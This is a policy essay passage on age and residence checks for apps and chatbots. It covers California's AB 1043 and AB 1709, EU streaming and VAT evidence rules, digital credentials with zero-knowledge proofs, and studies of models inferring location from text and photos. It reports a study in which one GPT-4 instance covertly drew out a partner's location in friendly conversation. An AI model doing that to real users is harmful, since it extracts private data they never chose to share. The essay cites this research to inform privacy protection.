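Critics object that the act requires too little checking and reveals too much. Biometric Update's *App store age brackets power California age assurance law* reports that critics consider self-declared age one of the weakest forms of age assurance, since a 15-year-old who wants pornography will readily claim to be 18. European regulators also give self-declaration alone little weight for high-risk content. Transformer describes a similar weakness in Apple's existing system, where a child may persuade a parent to enter a false age or may use a second phone.

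EFF's *A.B. 1043's Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone* (2026) objects that the signal can create many of the same censorship problems as mandatory verification. Once developers legally know that a user is a minor, they have a reason to avoid risk. A chatbot provider might refuse to discuss contraception with every user under 18, even where the law allows it.

Buffy Wicks, who wrote the act, calls it a "scalable, privacy-first approach" in her office's *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (2025). *California’s Online Age Verification Bill*, from the standards organization IEEE SA, notes that the act requires no identity documents or biometric scans. Utah and Texas have stricter laws. They require app stores to verify users' ages with commercially available or commercially reasonable methods, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth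 Online Safety*.

The defenders have the better argument about rules where an occasional lie does little harm. Many parents will enter the right age, and a child can't then type a new date of birth into each app. California's system also spares millions of adults from proving their age. The system works less well for rules that children badly want to escape, especially if their parents also think the rules are too strict.

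Four US senators have proposed a national version, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2026, described in Biometric Update's *US senators propose operating system-based age assurance framework*. Users would again enter their own date of birth, and most accounts for people under 17 would need a link to a parent or guardian. Browsers would pass the signal to websites that are already legally required to verify age, so the system would also cover people who use a restricted service in a browser without installing its app.

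### AB 1709 raises the stakes

California's next law makes the same declaration much more important. The act, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026), forbids platforms to give users under 16 "addictive" features, including autoplay and feeds that choose posts based on the user's past activity. Platforms can still offer them accounts without these features. Before providing an addictive feature, a platform must "verify" the user's age through the Digital Age Assurance Act. If that doesn't work, it must use the age determination required by SB 976, an earlier California law on addictive feeds.

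The word "verify" is misleading because the signal contains only what someone typed when setting up the device. Yet AB 1709 allows penalties of up to $50,000 per affected minor for a knowing violation and up to $25,000 for a negligent one.

AB 1709 applies to people who reside in California, so a Fresno teenager on holiday in Nevada is still protected, but a Nevada teenager visiting California is not. The act includes a method for establishing a user's age but none for establishing residence. An IP lookup would misclassify both teenagers, while asking which state they live in would classify both correctly if they answered honestly.

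The two California laws may also work against each other. Under AB 1043 alone, a child often loses little when their real age is entered. Once AB 1709 applies, a 14-year-old whose age is entered truthfully loses the usual feeds on social media apps such as TikTok. If the family responds by entering a false age, every other app on the device receives it too. A chatbot might then stop sending the reminders meant for minors.

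Meta, Google and TikTok sued on 4 November 2026 to block AB 1709, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026). They argue that the law violates free speech and a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what others post. TikTok also objects that a parent can't allow her 15-year-old's feed even if she approves of it and has set a 30-minute daily limit. Such parents are the most likely to enter a false age.

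EFF considers AB 1709 a ban on social media for people under 16 and a threat to the privacy of all Californians. EPIC (2026), another privacy organization, supports the act because legislators replaced an earlier ban on accounts with rules about design. On 24 November, Alajaji (2026) reported in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* that AB 1709 was still due to take effect on 1 January.

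### The incentive test

A provider can predict when declarations are likely to be reliable by asking what a user would gain from a false one. A self-interested user will lie when

G > L + pF

where G is what the user gains by escaping the right rule, L is what the user loses by getting the wrong one, p is the chance of being caught, and F is the penalty. Nobody checks a bare declaration, so p is close to zero and the result depends on G and L.

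| Rule | Gain from lying | Loss from lying | Is the user's word enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for returning a tenant's deposit | None | The wrong deadline | Yes |
| Hourly reminders for minors | Fewer interruptions | Reminders few teenagers would miss | Usually, because a lie does little harm |
| No addictive feeds under 16 | The usual feed | A protection the user may not want | Doubtful |
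| Betting allowed only in some states | The chance to bet | Little | No |

A user's declaration is enough when a norm serves the user, as with the deposit deadline, because the user gains nothing by lying, but it may not be enough when the norm restricts the user for other people's benefit. Rules for minors are harder to classify because they protect the same people they restrict. For these rules, the provider should consider what users want, since a teenager who finds a protection annoying has a reason to lie.

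How far a system can trust a user's word depends partly on whether the user has a reason to lie. According to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, OpenAI automatically places users who state an age between 13 and 17 in ChatGPT for Teens, and they can't turn off its protections. Few adults would want this, so OpenAI can safely believe someone who claims to be 15. It has less reason to believe someone who claims to be 18, and it also moves users to the teen version if its own system estimates that they are under 18. American courts reason similarly when they admit some second-hand statements because the speaker would be unlikely to make them if they were false.

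The test predicts how often people will lie, but not how much harm their lies do. A later check can make a lie harmless. For example, a chatbot that explains the rules on buying pseudoephedrine can accept any state the user names, because the pharmacist must check the buyer's identity before selling the drug.

The test also assumes that people lie only to get a different rule. Some give false answers to protect their privacy, especially if they can't see why a service needs the information. A chatbot that says "Deposit deadlines vary by state. Which state is the flat in?" gives them less reason to lie than a form that requires a home address.

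### ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates

Some users have a good reason to escape a local law. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) appeared on 6 February 2026, the day OpenAI published its policy on localization. It reported that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an AI group chaired by the UAE president's brother. People familiar with the plan said this version would reflect the local language, political outlook and limits on speech. One said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line.

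OpenAI officials told Albergotti that this version was for the government's own use. The public would keep the global ChatGPT, but OpenAI plans to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content and to tell users when it does so. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and ChatGPT tells someone who asks about gay rights that the request violates local law.

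Suppose a user in Dubai asks about a forbidden subject and says she is in Canada. She has much to gain from the lie and almost nothing to lose, so by the incentive test the provider should doubt her. It could demand GPS coordinates and a scan of nearby Wi-Fi networks, as betting companies do. But if she couldn't fake her location, ChatGPT would help enforce censorship. The check would also create a record that someone at a precise address in Dubai had asked about the subject and lied to get an answer. That record could endanger her more than not getting an answer.

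One reply is that OpenAI must obey the law where it operates, and can't offer a product in the UAE while choosing which Emirati laws apply to it. If it refused, the government could block ChatGPT, and people there would lose everything else it offers. They might also turn to a domestic system that hides its omissions. A company that enforces only the laws it likes would also exercise political power that nobody gave it. Thinking a law is unjust isn't enough reason to ignore it, since the 14-year-old in California thinks that too.

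These arguments justify applying the restriction, but they don't settle how hard the provider should try to catch people who evade it. The two users are also in different positions, because California restricts certain features to protect children, who remain free to read about the law and oppose it, while a ban on criticizing a government protects the people who imposed it. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights offers a standard that doesn't depend on a company's own politics. It allows limits on expression only if they are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as protecting other people's rights or public health. The UAE hasn't joined the treaty, but a company can still use the standard to decide which laws to enforce no more strictly than it must.

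For such a law, the provider should use the weakest evidence that the law accepts. It could apply the restriction when the IP address appears to be Emirati, which requires no new data, and take everyone else's word about where they are. It shouldn't demand the device's location, look for VPN users or record who tried to get around the restriction. If the government insisted on stronger proof, OpenAI would have to decide whether to comply or to withdraw from the country, as Bluesky withdrew from Mississippi.

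## Checking documents and digital credentials

When a user's word isn't enough, a provider can ask for evidence from a third party, such as a bank, town hall or licensing office. Most documents contain far more than the fact the provider needs. For example, a driver's license that proves residence in Ohio also shows the holder's name, photo, street address and date of birth.

EU law limits this excess by restricting which evidence some companies may demand and how they may use it. Newer digital credentials also limit it by letting a user prove one fact without revealing the rest.

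### The EU's rules for proving where a subscriber lives

Film and sports companies often license their work country by country, so streaming services used to cut off subscribers who traveled. Since April 2018, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1128 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Portability Regulation, has required paid services to give traveling subscribers the same content as at home. Article 4 treats the service as provided only in the subscriber's country of residence. A subscriber who lives in Italy keeps the Italian catalog while on holiday in Greece, and the service needs no Greek license.

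This gives people a reason to lie, since someone who lives in Greece might want the Italian catalog all year. Article 5 requires the provider to verify the country of residence when a contract starts and whenever it renews, using evidence chosen from eleven kinds. The table's last column, which isn't in the law, shows what else each kind may reveal.

| Evidence | Enough on its own? | What else it may reveal |
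|---|---|---|
| Identity document or electronic identification | Yes | Name, photo, date of birth |
| Payment details, such as a card number | Yes | The subscriber's bank |
| Location of a set-top box or similar device | Yes | Home address |
| Payment of a license fee, such as one for public broadcasting | Yes | Name and household |
| Internet or telephone contract | Yes | Address and phone number |
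| Public electoral roll | Yes | Address, and often citizenship |
| Public record of local tax payments | Yes | Address |
| Utility bill | Yes | Address and energy use |
| Billing or postal address | Only if a public official register contains the postal address | Home address |
| The subscriber's own declaration of address | No | Home address |
| IP address check | No | Rough location at that moment |

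The provider may use at most two of these, and they must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". *The Portability Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/1128)*, a legal commentary by Engels and Nordemann (2018), explains that the last three kinds need support because people can manipulate them more easily. It also argues that one strong item should normally be enough, and that a provider should start with evidence it already has. For a paid service, that usually means the payment details.

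During the contract, the provider may repeat the check only if it has reasonable doubts about where the subscriber lives. It may then rely on the IP address alone, but it must collect the result in binary form, recording only whether the subscriber is in the home country and not, for example, that she is in Greece. Engels and Nordemann say that a single visit from abroad doesn't justify a new check, because the law exists to protect travelers, but several months of use from the same foreign country might.

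Under Article 8, the provider may use the evidence only to verify residence, may not pass it to film companies or any other third party, and must destroy it "immediately and irreversibly" once the check is complete. After that, the provider needs to keep only the name of the user's country of residence.

Under the law, subscribers who won't provide evidence of where they live lose the right to use the service abroad but can still use it at home. The owners of the films can also waive the check. A chatbot law that protects children has no obvious equivalent to this waiver, because no company can waive the protection on children's behalf.

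### How streaming companies applied the rules

The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EU) 2017/1128 on cross-border portability* (2022) drew on a study of 73 services that offered video, music, games, books or sport. Of the providers surveyed, 62% checked IP addresses and 54% used payment information, most often together. Only 17% used electronic identification. Most providers relied on information they had collected when the customer subscribed, so the check required little new data.

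Smaller companies found verifying residence harder. More than half of the small and medium-sized video and sports services said it was challenging or very challenging, partly because they had to avoid collecting too much information. Two consumer organizations had received complaints about providers that used more than two kinds of evidence, or demanded residency permits and rental contracts.

At least ten services also limited, or planned to limit, how long subscribers could stay abroad. The periods ranged from 14 days to a year, after which subscribers typically had to log in from home. The regulation doesn't allow such limits. The legal test is where a subscriber resides, but a login requirement tests only whether she has been home recently. A student who spends a year in another country may still reside at home.

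Only a third of the providers reported any attempts to cheat, and those reported very few. This suggests that light checks can work, but providers can't count the cheating they don't detect, and for many of them, travelers made up less than 5% of subscribers. The gain from cheating was also modest. A person who wants to place an illegal bet or escape a ban has a stronger motive than someone who wants to watch another country's films.

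### Location evidence for sales tax

The Portability Regulation doesn't apply to taxation, so a streaming service or a paid chatbot may have to establish the same customer's country again under different rules. Each EU country sets its own rates of value added tax (VAT), a sales tax. For digital services sold to consumers, the rate generally depends on where the customer has a permanent address or usually lives.

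*Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/2459* (Council of the European Union, 2017) normally requires a seller to have two pieces of evidence that don't contradict each other. The UK's copy of the EU's list of evidence, *Place of taxable transactions*, includes the billing address, the IP address, bank details, the country code of the phone's SIM card, the location of a landline and "other commercially relevant information". If the seller's sales of this kind don't exceed €100,000 in the current and previous year, one piece is enough, but it must come from someone other than the seller or the customer, such as a bank.

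For some services, the law presumes where the customer is. For example, it presumes that a customer who receives a service through a mobile network is in the country identified by the SIM card's country code. Ireland's tax authority, Revenue, explains in its manual *Telecommunications, broadcasting and electronic (TBE) services* (2021) that a seller needs three consistent pieces of evidence to override such a presumption. Revenue accepts that complete accuracy may be difficult and asks sellers to make their best efforts.

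| | Streaming abroad | VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of evidence | At most two items | At least two items, or one for small sellers |
| IP address | Needs a stronger item beside it at sign-up | Counts as one item |
| Customer's declaration | Needs a stronger item beside it | Not on the list by name |
| Afterwards | Destroy the evidence at once | Keep it for ten years, under the EU's one-stop tax scheme |

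The streaming law limits what a company may keep in order to protect the subscriber, while the tax law requires it to keep certain records to protect public revenue. A company may therefore have to destroy an IP address held for one purpose and keep the same address for the other. A provider that wants to minimize data should store the two sets of records separately, so that people who run the service can't browse the tax evidence.

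Both laws require knowing only a person's country, and ordinary commercial records are enough to establish it. A chatbot provider often already has such records for paying customers, and an American billing address usually identifies the state as well. The provider has no similar evidence about people who use the free version, so checking their documents is tempting.

### What European regulators require of age checks

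Regulators have given much more thought to proving age than to proving residence. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025) sets out how age checks can comply with the GDPR. The Board consists mainly of the EU's national privacy regulators. Most of the statement's principles apply equally well to residence checks.

One principle requires the provider to show that it needs the check. A service that checks every user's age before showing even content that suits all ages would fail this test. By the same reasoning, a chatbot shouldn't demand proof of residence from everyone at sign-up just because one feature has different rules in one state.

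The provider should also receive only the result it needs. The Board suggests that a third party could check a person's age and issue a token, so that the service receives only "over" or "under". For residence, the provider would receive only the person's rule group.

The Board says age checks shouldn't give providers new ways to "identify, locate, profile or track" people. A residence check can't fully meet this standard because it has to reveal something about where a person lives. But it needn't reveal the street, and the provider can avoid using the answer for advertising.

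People without a suitable document or phone need another way to prove their age, and people who get a wrong result need a way to contest it. The Board also recommends considering a no-log policy, under which the provider keeps no record of the personal data used in the check. It tells providers to expect security breaches as more companies check ages.

Unlike proof that a user is over 18, proof that she lives in Ohio can become outdated, because she may move. A residence token therefore needs an expiry date, and each renewal requires another check.

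### Australia's trial and the Discord leak

The Australian government commissioned a trial of age assurance before its ban on social media accounts for people under 16 took effect in December 2025. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing company, examined more than 60 products from 48 companies. Its final report concluded that age assurance could be private and effective, but that no single method suited every service.

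In the trial, age verification, which relies on documents or other trusted records, was about 97% accurate on average. Estimating age from faces was less precise. According to preliminary results that the Australian broadcaster ABC reported in June 2025, software guessed students' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases.

At 97% accuracy, a check taken by a million people gives 30,000 of them the wrong result, and they need a way to appeal. The trial also found that some companies were keeping data nobody had asked them to keep, because they expected that regulators, police or coroners might one day want to retrace a person's checks.

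Such data can be exposed in a breach. In October 2025, Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, disclosed that an intruder had accessed customer support information through an outside contractor. Discord said the intruder may have obtained images of government identity documents from about 70,000 users. People who claimed responsibility said they had far more, which Discord denied.

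The images came from users who had appealed decisions about their age. A company can therefore delete everything from its main check immediately and still accumulate passport images through appeals. The people most exposed are those whom the first check failed, who may include adults who look young. If Discord's contractor had followed a rule like Article 8 of the Portability Regulation by destroying each image as soon as it settled the appeal, the intruder could have reached only the images from open cases.

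### The argument over strong checks

Advocates for child safety consider these risks worth taking. Megan Garcia's son took his own life at 14 after talking to a Character.AI chatbot for months. In September 2025, Transformer reports, she asked a US Senate subcommittee for "proper age verification" that would keep everyone under 18 off such services. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, said at the same hearing that AI companions shouldn't be available to children below a certain age.

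Supporters of age checks base their case on how severe the harm is and how many children it might reach. About two-thirds of American teenagers have used a chatbot, according to a Pew Research study cited by Transformer. OpenAI says about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure covers all ages and doesn't show that the chatbot caused the distress, so it can't be used to estimate how many lives an age check would save. But a date-of-birth box clearly won't keep out a 14-year-old who is attached to a companion chatbot.

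EFF opposes these checks. Its policy analyst Joe Mullin told Transformer that every form of age verification invades privacy and that no system is "even close to perfect". Collections of identity documents attract thieves, and governments could use them to link people's names to what they read and write. Adults unwilling to take those risks may give up lawful services or stop asking about sensitive subjects.

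Mullin is right that every check reduces users' privacy to some extent, but this doesn't settle whether a particular check is justified. Garcia's argument is strong for a companion that forms intimate relationships with users, and much weaker for a chatbot that explains tenancy law. It also gives little support to checks on residence, because a provider that protects every minor, wherever they live, needs to know only its users' ages.

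### How a yes/no proof works

A *yes/no proof* is a digital proof that a statement about a person is true, without revealing the underlying data. It usually involves three parties. The *issuer*, such as a state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), vouches for the facts. The *wallet*, an app on the user's phone, stores the issuer's credential. The *verifier* is the service that requests the proof.

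Suppose a social media platform needs to know whether a user lives in California, because the state's law against addictive feeds covers only residents. California already offers digital driver's licenses, and the international standard for them has a separate optional field for the state of residence. In simplified form, a check could work like this:

1. The DMV checks the person's documents once. It converts each field of the license into a *digest*, a short string of characters that nobody can practically turn back into the original, and signs the list of digests.
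2. The wallet stores the fields and the signed list.
3. The platform asks for the state of residence and sends a random number.
4. The user approves the request with a PIN or fingerprint.
5. The wallet sends the state field and the signed list of digests. It also signs the random number with a secret key in the phone, which shows that nobody has copied the license from another device.
6. The platform converts the state field into a digest, finds it on the list, and confirms the DMV's signature. It doesn't have to contact the DMV.

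The digest for each field is

d = H(salt, field name, value)

where H is the function that produces digests and the salt is a random number. Without the salt, the platform could calculate the digests of all 50 state names and find the one on the list. It could do the same with every possible date of birth. The wallet sends the salt only for the field that the user agrees to reveal, so the others stay hidden. The Board calls this *selective disclosure*.

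| Party | What it has after the check | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | The full license record, which it had already | The name of the platform, and the fact that a check took place |
| Wallet | The full license and the request | Nothing, so the user has to trust the company that made the app |
| Platform | "California", and proof that the DMV signed it | The user's name, street and date of birth |

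California had about 39.5 million of the 331 million Americans in 2020, so learning that a user lives there reveals about 3.1 bits of identifying information. A photo of the user's whole license would reveal all 28.3 bits needed to identify one person in the country.

Even if the same user proved only that she was over 18, the platform would still see that California's DMV had signed the credential, and could infer that she probably lives in California. Signatures from issuers in smaller places reveal more. Malta has about 0.57 million of the EU's 450 million people, so a Maltese issuer's signature reveals nearly 10 bits of information, however little else the user discloses.

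For the same reason, selective disclosure can't easily hide which state in a rule group a user lives in. A teenager in Hawaii who wants to prove only that she lives in one of the four states with hourly reminders would still have to show a signature from Hawaii. To hide which of the four states signed, she would need a more advanced proof.

### How repeated proofs can reveal who someone is

The only personal detail the platform receives in this example is "California", which carries 3.1 bits of information. But the list of digests and the signature are unique to one license, so if the wallet sends them every time, they identify the holder like a serial number. Two websites that compare their records can then tell that the same person visited both, and if one knows her name, the other can learn it.

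*Batch issuance* reduces this problem. The DMV gives the wallet many copies of the license at once, each with its own salts, phone key and signature, and the wallet uses each copy only once. The websites then have no shared values to compare, unless the copies have other details in common, such as an issue time recorded to the second.

But the DMV knows which copies it gave to whom. If it kept a list and a website gave it a signature, the two could identify the user. The DMV could also estimate how often she uses her license online, though not where, because she needs new copies regularly. Someone who proves her residence once a day would use up a batch of 30 in a month.

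A *zero-knowledge proof* hides the signature. The wallet computes a proof that it holds a license with a valid DMV signature and "California" in the state field, and it sends only the proof. Each proof looks different, so even the DMV and the website together can't use it to identify the license. In 2025 Google published software that produces such proofs from existing types of credentials.

The European Data Protection Board recommends making batch issuance or zero-knowledge proofs available where age checks could put privacy at high risk. It wants users to remain unlinkable even if the parties collude or someone steals their data.

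Alexis Hancock, EFF's director of engineering, told Transformer that zero-knowledge proofs have limited benefits, because companies can easily combine other signals into a profile. Her objection applies strongly to chatbots, because a user who sends a perfect proof through her usual account has also given the provider her email address, her IP address and months of conversations. The proof keeps the provider from learning her street from her license, but it can't remove what the provider has already learned. Such proofs help most when people can use a service without an account.

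### People who would rather not prove it

In the California example, the technique works only if the user cooperates. A 14-year-old in Fresno who wants the usual feed has no reason to send "California: yes", because she would then lose it. If the platform treats everyone without a proof as a resident of another state, she can keep the feed by not sending one.

To prevent this, the platform would have to treat everyone as a Californian until they proved otherwise. About 88% of Americans live in other states, so the law doesn't cover most of the people it would ask for proof. Adults in California would also have to prove their age.

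The EU's streaming law avoids this problem because subscribers want to prove where they live, as does someone claiming a discount for local residents. A yes/no proof suits a rule that gives people something, but when a rule takes something away, most of the proof has to come from people the rule doesn't apply to.

### Where the EU's app and wallets stand

The European Commission published the design of an age-verification app in July 2025, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain agreed to test it first. A user proves her age to the app once, for example with an identity card, and can then show websites that she is over 18 without giving her name. The Commission meant the app as a first step toward the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a broader system that stores official documents on a phone.

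The Commission's app now has many competitors. Biometric Update's *hashID launches digital wallet with privacy-first age checks and encrypted messaging* quotes Stephan Bergmann, who runs a Spanish company that sells one of them. He says the Commission's app uses its own type of credential, so a website that accepts national wallets may need separate software for it. The app checks age and can't show where someone lives.

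EU countries must offer their citizens and residents a digital ID wallet by 24 December 2026, and many will be late. Italy opened its wallet to the public on 23 November, according to Biometric Update's *Italy opens digital ID wallet to public with legally valid driving licenses*, which lists Denmark and France as the only other countries with live wallets. But Liang (2026), in *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, reported in September that Romania had also launched one, so the count may depend on what qualifies.

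| Country | Status of the national wallet |
|---|---|
| Denmark, France | Live by late November |
| Italy | Open to the public since 23 November |
| Romania | Launch reported in September, but missing from the November count |
| Germany | Due on 2 January 2027 |
| Finland | Expected in 2027 |
| Bulgaria | Unlikely to meet the deadline |

The German date comes from Biometric Update's *Dutch coalition launches MyCheck digital identity wallet in push for sovereignty*, and the Finnish and Bulgarian forecasts from Biometric Update's *Finland, Bulgaria establish oversight for EUDI Wallet, but differ in practical readiness*.

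A chatbot provider can't necessarily use a wallet that has launched. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* found that the European Commission's register didn't yet list any national wallet as certified. Jon Ølnes of Signicat, a digital identity company, expects that meeting all the formal requirements could take until late 2027. Only companies registered in an EU country can sign up to request data from the wallets. Large AI companies with European subsidiaries can sign up through them, but a small American developer without one can't, even if it has users in Spain.

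The wallets may eventually let people prove where they live without giving a full address. The EU's specifications for the wallet's core identity data have separate fields for country, region, city and street, so a user could send "country of residence: Italy" and nothing else. But these fields are optional, and a provider can't assume every country will fill them in. Bergmann points out that even the "over 18" field is optional, and that countries don't all store it in the same way.

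Italy's wallet can also hold a certificate of residence. But a digital copy protects privacy only if the user can show one part of it without the rest. If the issuer has put the whole address in a single field, the user must reveal all of it to prove which country they live in.

Demand for the wallets could grow quickly. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would extend age checks to AI services as well as social media, app stores and games. The proposal treats the wallets as the long-term way to verify age, according to *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026). In November the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, called for the act to prohibit estimating age from faces. A ban would protect people's biometric data but remove an alternative for people who have no documents.

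### Missing documents and outdated addresses

Cryptography can show that a credential is genuine, but it doesn't help people who have no credential. About 2.6 million Americans lack any government identity document, according to a 2024 University of Maryland report that Transformer cites, and many more have one that isn't up to date. Younger people and people of color are overrepresented in both groups. Digital credentials also exclude others, including people without a recent smartphone. Italy's wallet, for example, initially requires an electronic identity card and the government's app.

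A credential is also only as accurate as the record behind it. The Maryland researchers estimated that 28.6 million American adults had a valid driver's license that didn't show both their current name and their current address. Many of them have probably changed their name or moved within the same state, which doesn't affect which state's laws apply. But a person who has just moved from Ohio to Michigan can give a valid proof that she lives in Ohio, and asking her where she lives would be more accurate than relying on her license.

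Even an up-to-date register may not contain the fact that matters legally. The Frenchman who worked in Paris and had his family home in Ireland could have held a valid document with an address in either country, and the court would still have had to decide where his life was centered. A credential can prove that an official record contains a certain address, but not where the person is habitually resident or where they are today.

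A provider should let users correct information from a credential as well as the system's guesses. When a rule has little at stake, the provider can accept a user's word that she has moved. When a rule requires proof, the provider can accept a recent lease or utility bill with everything blacked out except the name, date and state, and delete the copy after checking it.

### When proof becomes cheap

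Document checks used to be slow and expensive, which gave companies a reason to avoid them. Digital proofs remove that reason. Bergmann told Biometric Update that his company aims to charge less than one euro cent per check, and it has demonstrated a 2.4-second check on a watch. He expects that nobody will pay much for proof of age once people can provide it with a credential signed by the state.

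He is selling the technology, so his target price may be optimistic. But if he is roughly right, websites that would never have asked for a passport may ask for a yes/no proof simply because they can. Users may come to approve these requests as automatically as they accept cookies, and more and more services may turn away people without credentials.

As with rule groups, a service can combine the answers. Six well-chosen yes/no questions are enough to identify which of the 50 American states a user lives in, because six answers can combine in 64 ways. Seven are enough to find a person's age in years. A service that repeats the residence question every week will also learn roughly when the user moved.

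The EU wallet has a partial safeguard. Companies must register what data they intend to request and may not ask for anything else, but the rule doesn't limit how often they ask. Under the streaming law, a provider may check residence only when a contract starts or renews, or when it has reasonable doubts. A law that lets chatbot providers demand digital proof of residence could include the same restriction.

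## Inferring the fact from what the user writes or shows

A provider can infer the fact from the conversation without asking the user for proof or any other information. A user who complains about her commute and uploads a photo of a broken gate may have given enough clues to identify her city. The provider already has the text and the photo, so this method seems not to reduce her privacy.

An inference creates new personal information about the user. If she complains about traffic and the system infers that she lives in Melbourne, the provider now holds that information as well as the complaint. She didn't offer it, may not know the provider has it, and can't correct it if it is wrong. The GDPR still protects it, because the regulation covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including information that a company has inferred.

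Reading a place that the user has named, as in "my landlord in Columbus, Ohio", is not inference in this sense.

### How well models locate people from text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was from Melbourne, where this way of turning across traffic is common.

Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 profiles from the discussion site Reddit, with an average of 11 comments each. The researchers first read the profiles and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, including location, place of birth, age and income. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the hardest cases, while the models received only the comments. GPT-4's answers matched the researchers' for 86.2% of locations and 92.7% of places of birth.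 The researchers estimate that using a model for this work costs a hundredth as much as using a person.

These percentages cover only the 232 of 520 people whose location the researchers were reasonably sure of, so GPT-4 matched about 200 profiles, or 38% of the total. The researchers' own reading of each profile served as the correct answer, and nobody checked it against an address. They also picked forums where people were likely to mention personal details. But models have improved greatly since 2023, and a regular chatbot user soon writes more than 11 messages.

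Removing place names often fails to hide a writer's location. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that deleted every location, organization, event and date it detected. GPT-4 still identified about 55% of the locations correctly, because slang and local phrases remained. Across all the attributes tested this way, the tool reduced GPT-4's accuracy most on comments that stated the fact outright, from 85.0% to 43.9%. On the comments that people found hardest to interpret, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%.

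A chatbot can also draw the clues out. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 make friendly conversation while trying to learn where its partner lived. The partner was a second copy of GPT-4, playing a person and instructed not to reveal the location. The first copy identified the location correctly in 60.3% of 224 conversations. Real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated ones.

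### How well models locate photos

Chatbot users also upload photos, for example to ask about a damaged wall or a parking sign. For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 photos in California that resembled ordinary social media posts, including selfies and pictures of private homes. They asked 13 models where each photo was taken, and gave the same task to 268 people with no special training.

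California's privacy law treats location data as "precise geolocation", a sensitive category, if it places someone within a radius of 1,850 feet (564 meters). When the reasoning models in the test gave a usable answer, their first guess was that close 11.6% of the time. With three guesses, the average rose to 15.0%, and GPT-5 reached 22.0%. Excluding Anthropic's Claude models, which seldom gave an address, the reasoning models were about twice as likely as the untrained people to get that close.

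The results for Claude show that a model can decline to give an address, but the model may still have worked one out. If a provider only stops its model from stating a location, the system may still use one.

Luo and colleagues also express the loss of privacy in bits. For a model that always answers, their formula reduces to

log2(A / (π · m · d))

where A is the Earth's land area, m is the median error and d is the average error. (They multiply the result by 100.) Without the multiplier, the reasoning models other than Claude averaged 14.2 bits. For a model that always answers, that corresponds to an area of about 8,000 square kilometers, a little over half the size of Connecticut. These bits measure land rather than people, so they say nothing directly about the size of the user's anonymity set.

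California is only one state, and photos taken there may show unusually familiar scenery. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 525 outdoor photos from six regions of the world, after removing famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the place. The table shows how often two smaller commercial models came close to the right location, for less than 20 cents per photo. The last column shows the results after Shi and colleagues applied their own protection.

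| Model | Within 25 km | Within 1 km | Within 1 km after protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58.5% | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.4% | 17.0% | 2.5% |

The protection edits small details in a photo so that they point to a similar-looking place elsewhere. The median location error rose from tens of kilometers to more than a thousand, although attackers who accounted for such edits did somewhat better.

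Shi and colleagues found that broad features of a scene, such as vegetation and terrain, mainly gave the models a rough location, while small distinctive details gave the precise one. A user can crop out a house number but not every sign of the climate, so the coarse facts that most local rules depend on are the hardest to keep out of a photo.

Even so, photos are a poor basis for applying the law. The better model was more than 25 kilometers off for about four photos in ten, and a correct guess shows only where someone took the picture, which may be a place they visited on holiday. A system that relied on photos would also give bad answers to people who disguise their location. If a tenant in Ohio edits her photo to suggest another state, she could get that state's deposit deadline.

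People may not expect an AI system to infer such facts from what they share. In *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs*, Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues (2025) gave 19 people an app that showed what a widely available model could infer about where the photos they were about to share were taken. After two weeks, interviews suggested that the participants had become more aware of the risk and intended to share photos more carefully. The group was small and young, and the study recorded intentions rather than later behavior. But the participants already posted photos every week, so a provider shouldn't assume that someone who uploads a photo has agreed to reveal where she is.

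### What a country-level setting still protects

A privacy setting that shares only the user's country is a limit on *collection*, because it restricts what information reaches the provider. A limit on *inference* restricts what the provider works out from information it already has.

Suppose a user in Hartford turns on such a setting, which limits what the provider records and uses, and the chatbot stores only "United States". The country reveals 4.6 bits of identifying information, while the city would reveal 16.0. But if her messages mention enough local details for a model to infer Hartford, the provider or anyone else who obtains them could still learn the other 11.4 bits.

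The setting still hides the city from anyone who receives the location field without the messages, such as an outside firm that supplies business listings. It also prevents the city from affecting answers, as long as the system doesn't infer the city again.

Outsiders can check a limit on collection more easily than a limit on inference. A researcher can record what an app sends from a phone but can't see what happens to a message on the provider's servers, so users have to rely largely on the provider's promises about inference.

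### Promises a provider can keep

The first promise is not to infer location in order to choose a local rule. The system runs no step that guesses where the user is, and it asks no small talk questions designed to find out. This promise is harder to keep than it sounds, because a language model may guess the user's location without being instructed to. The models in Wang and Suresh's experiment often did so from the language of the prompt.

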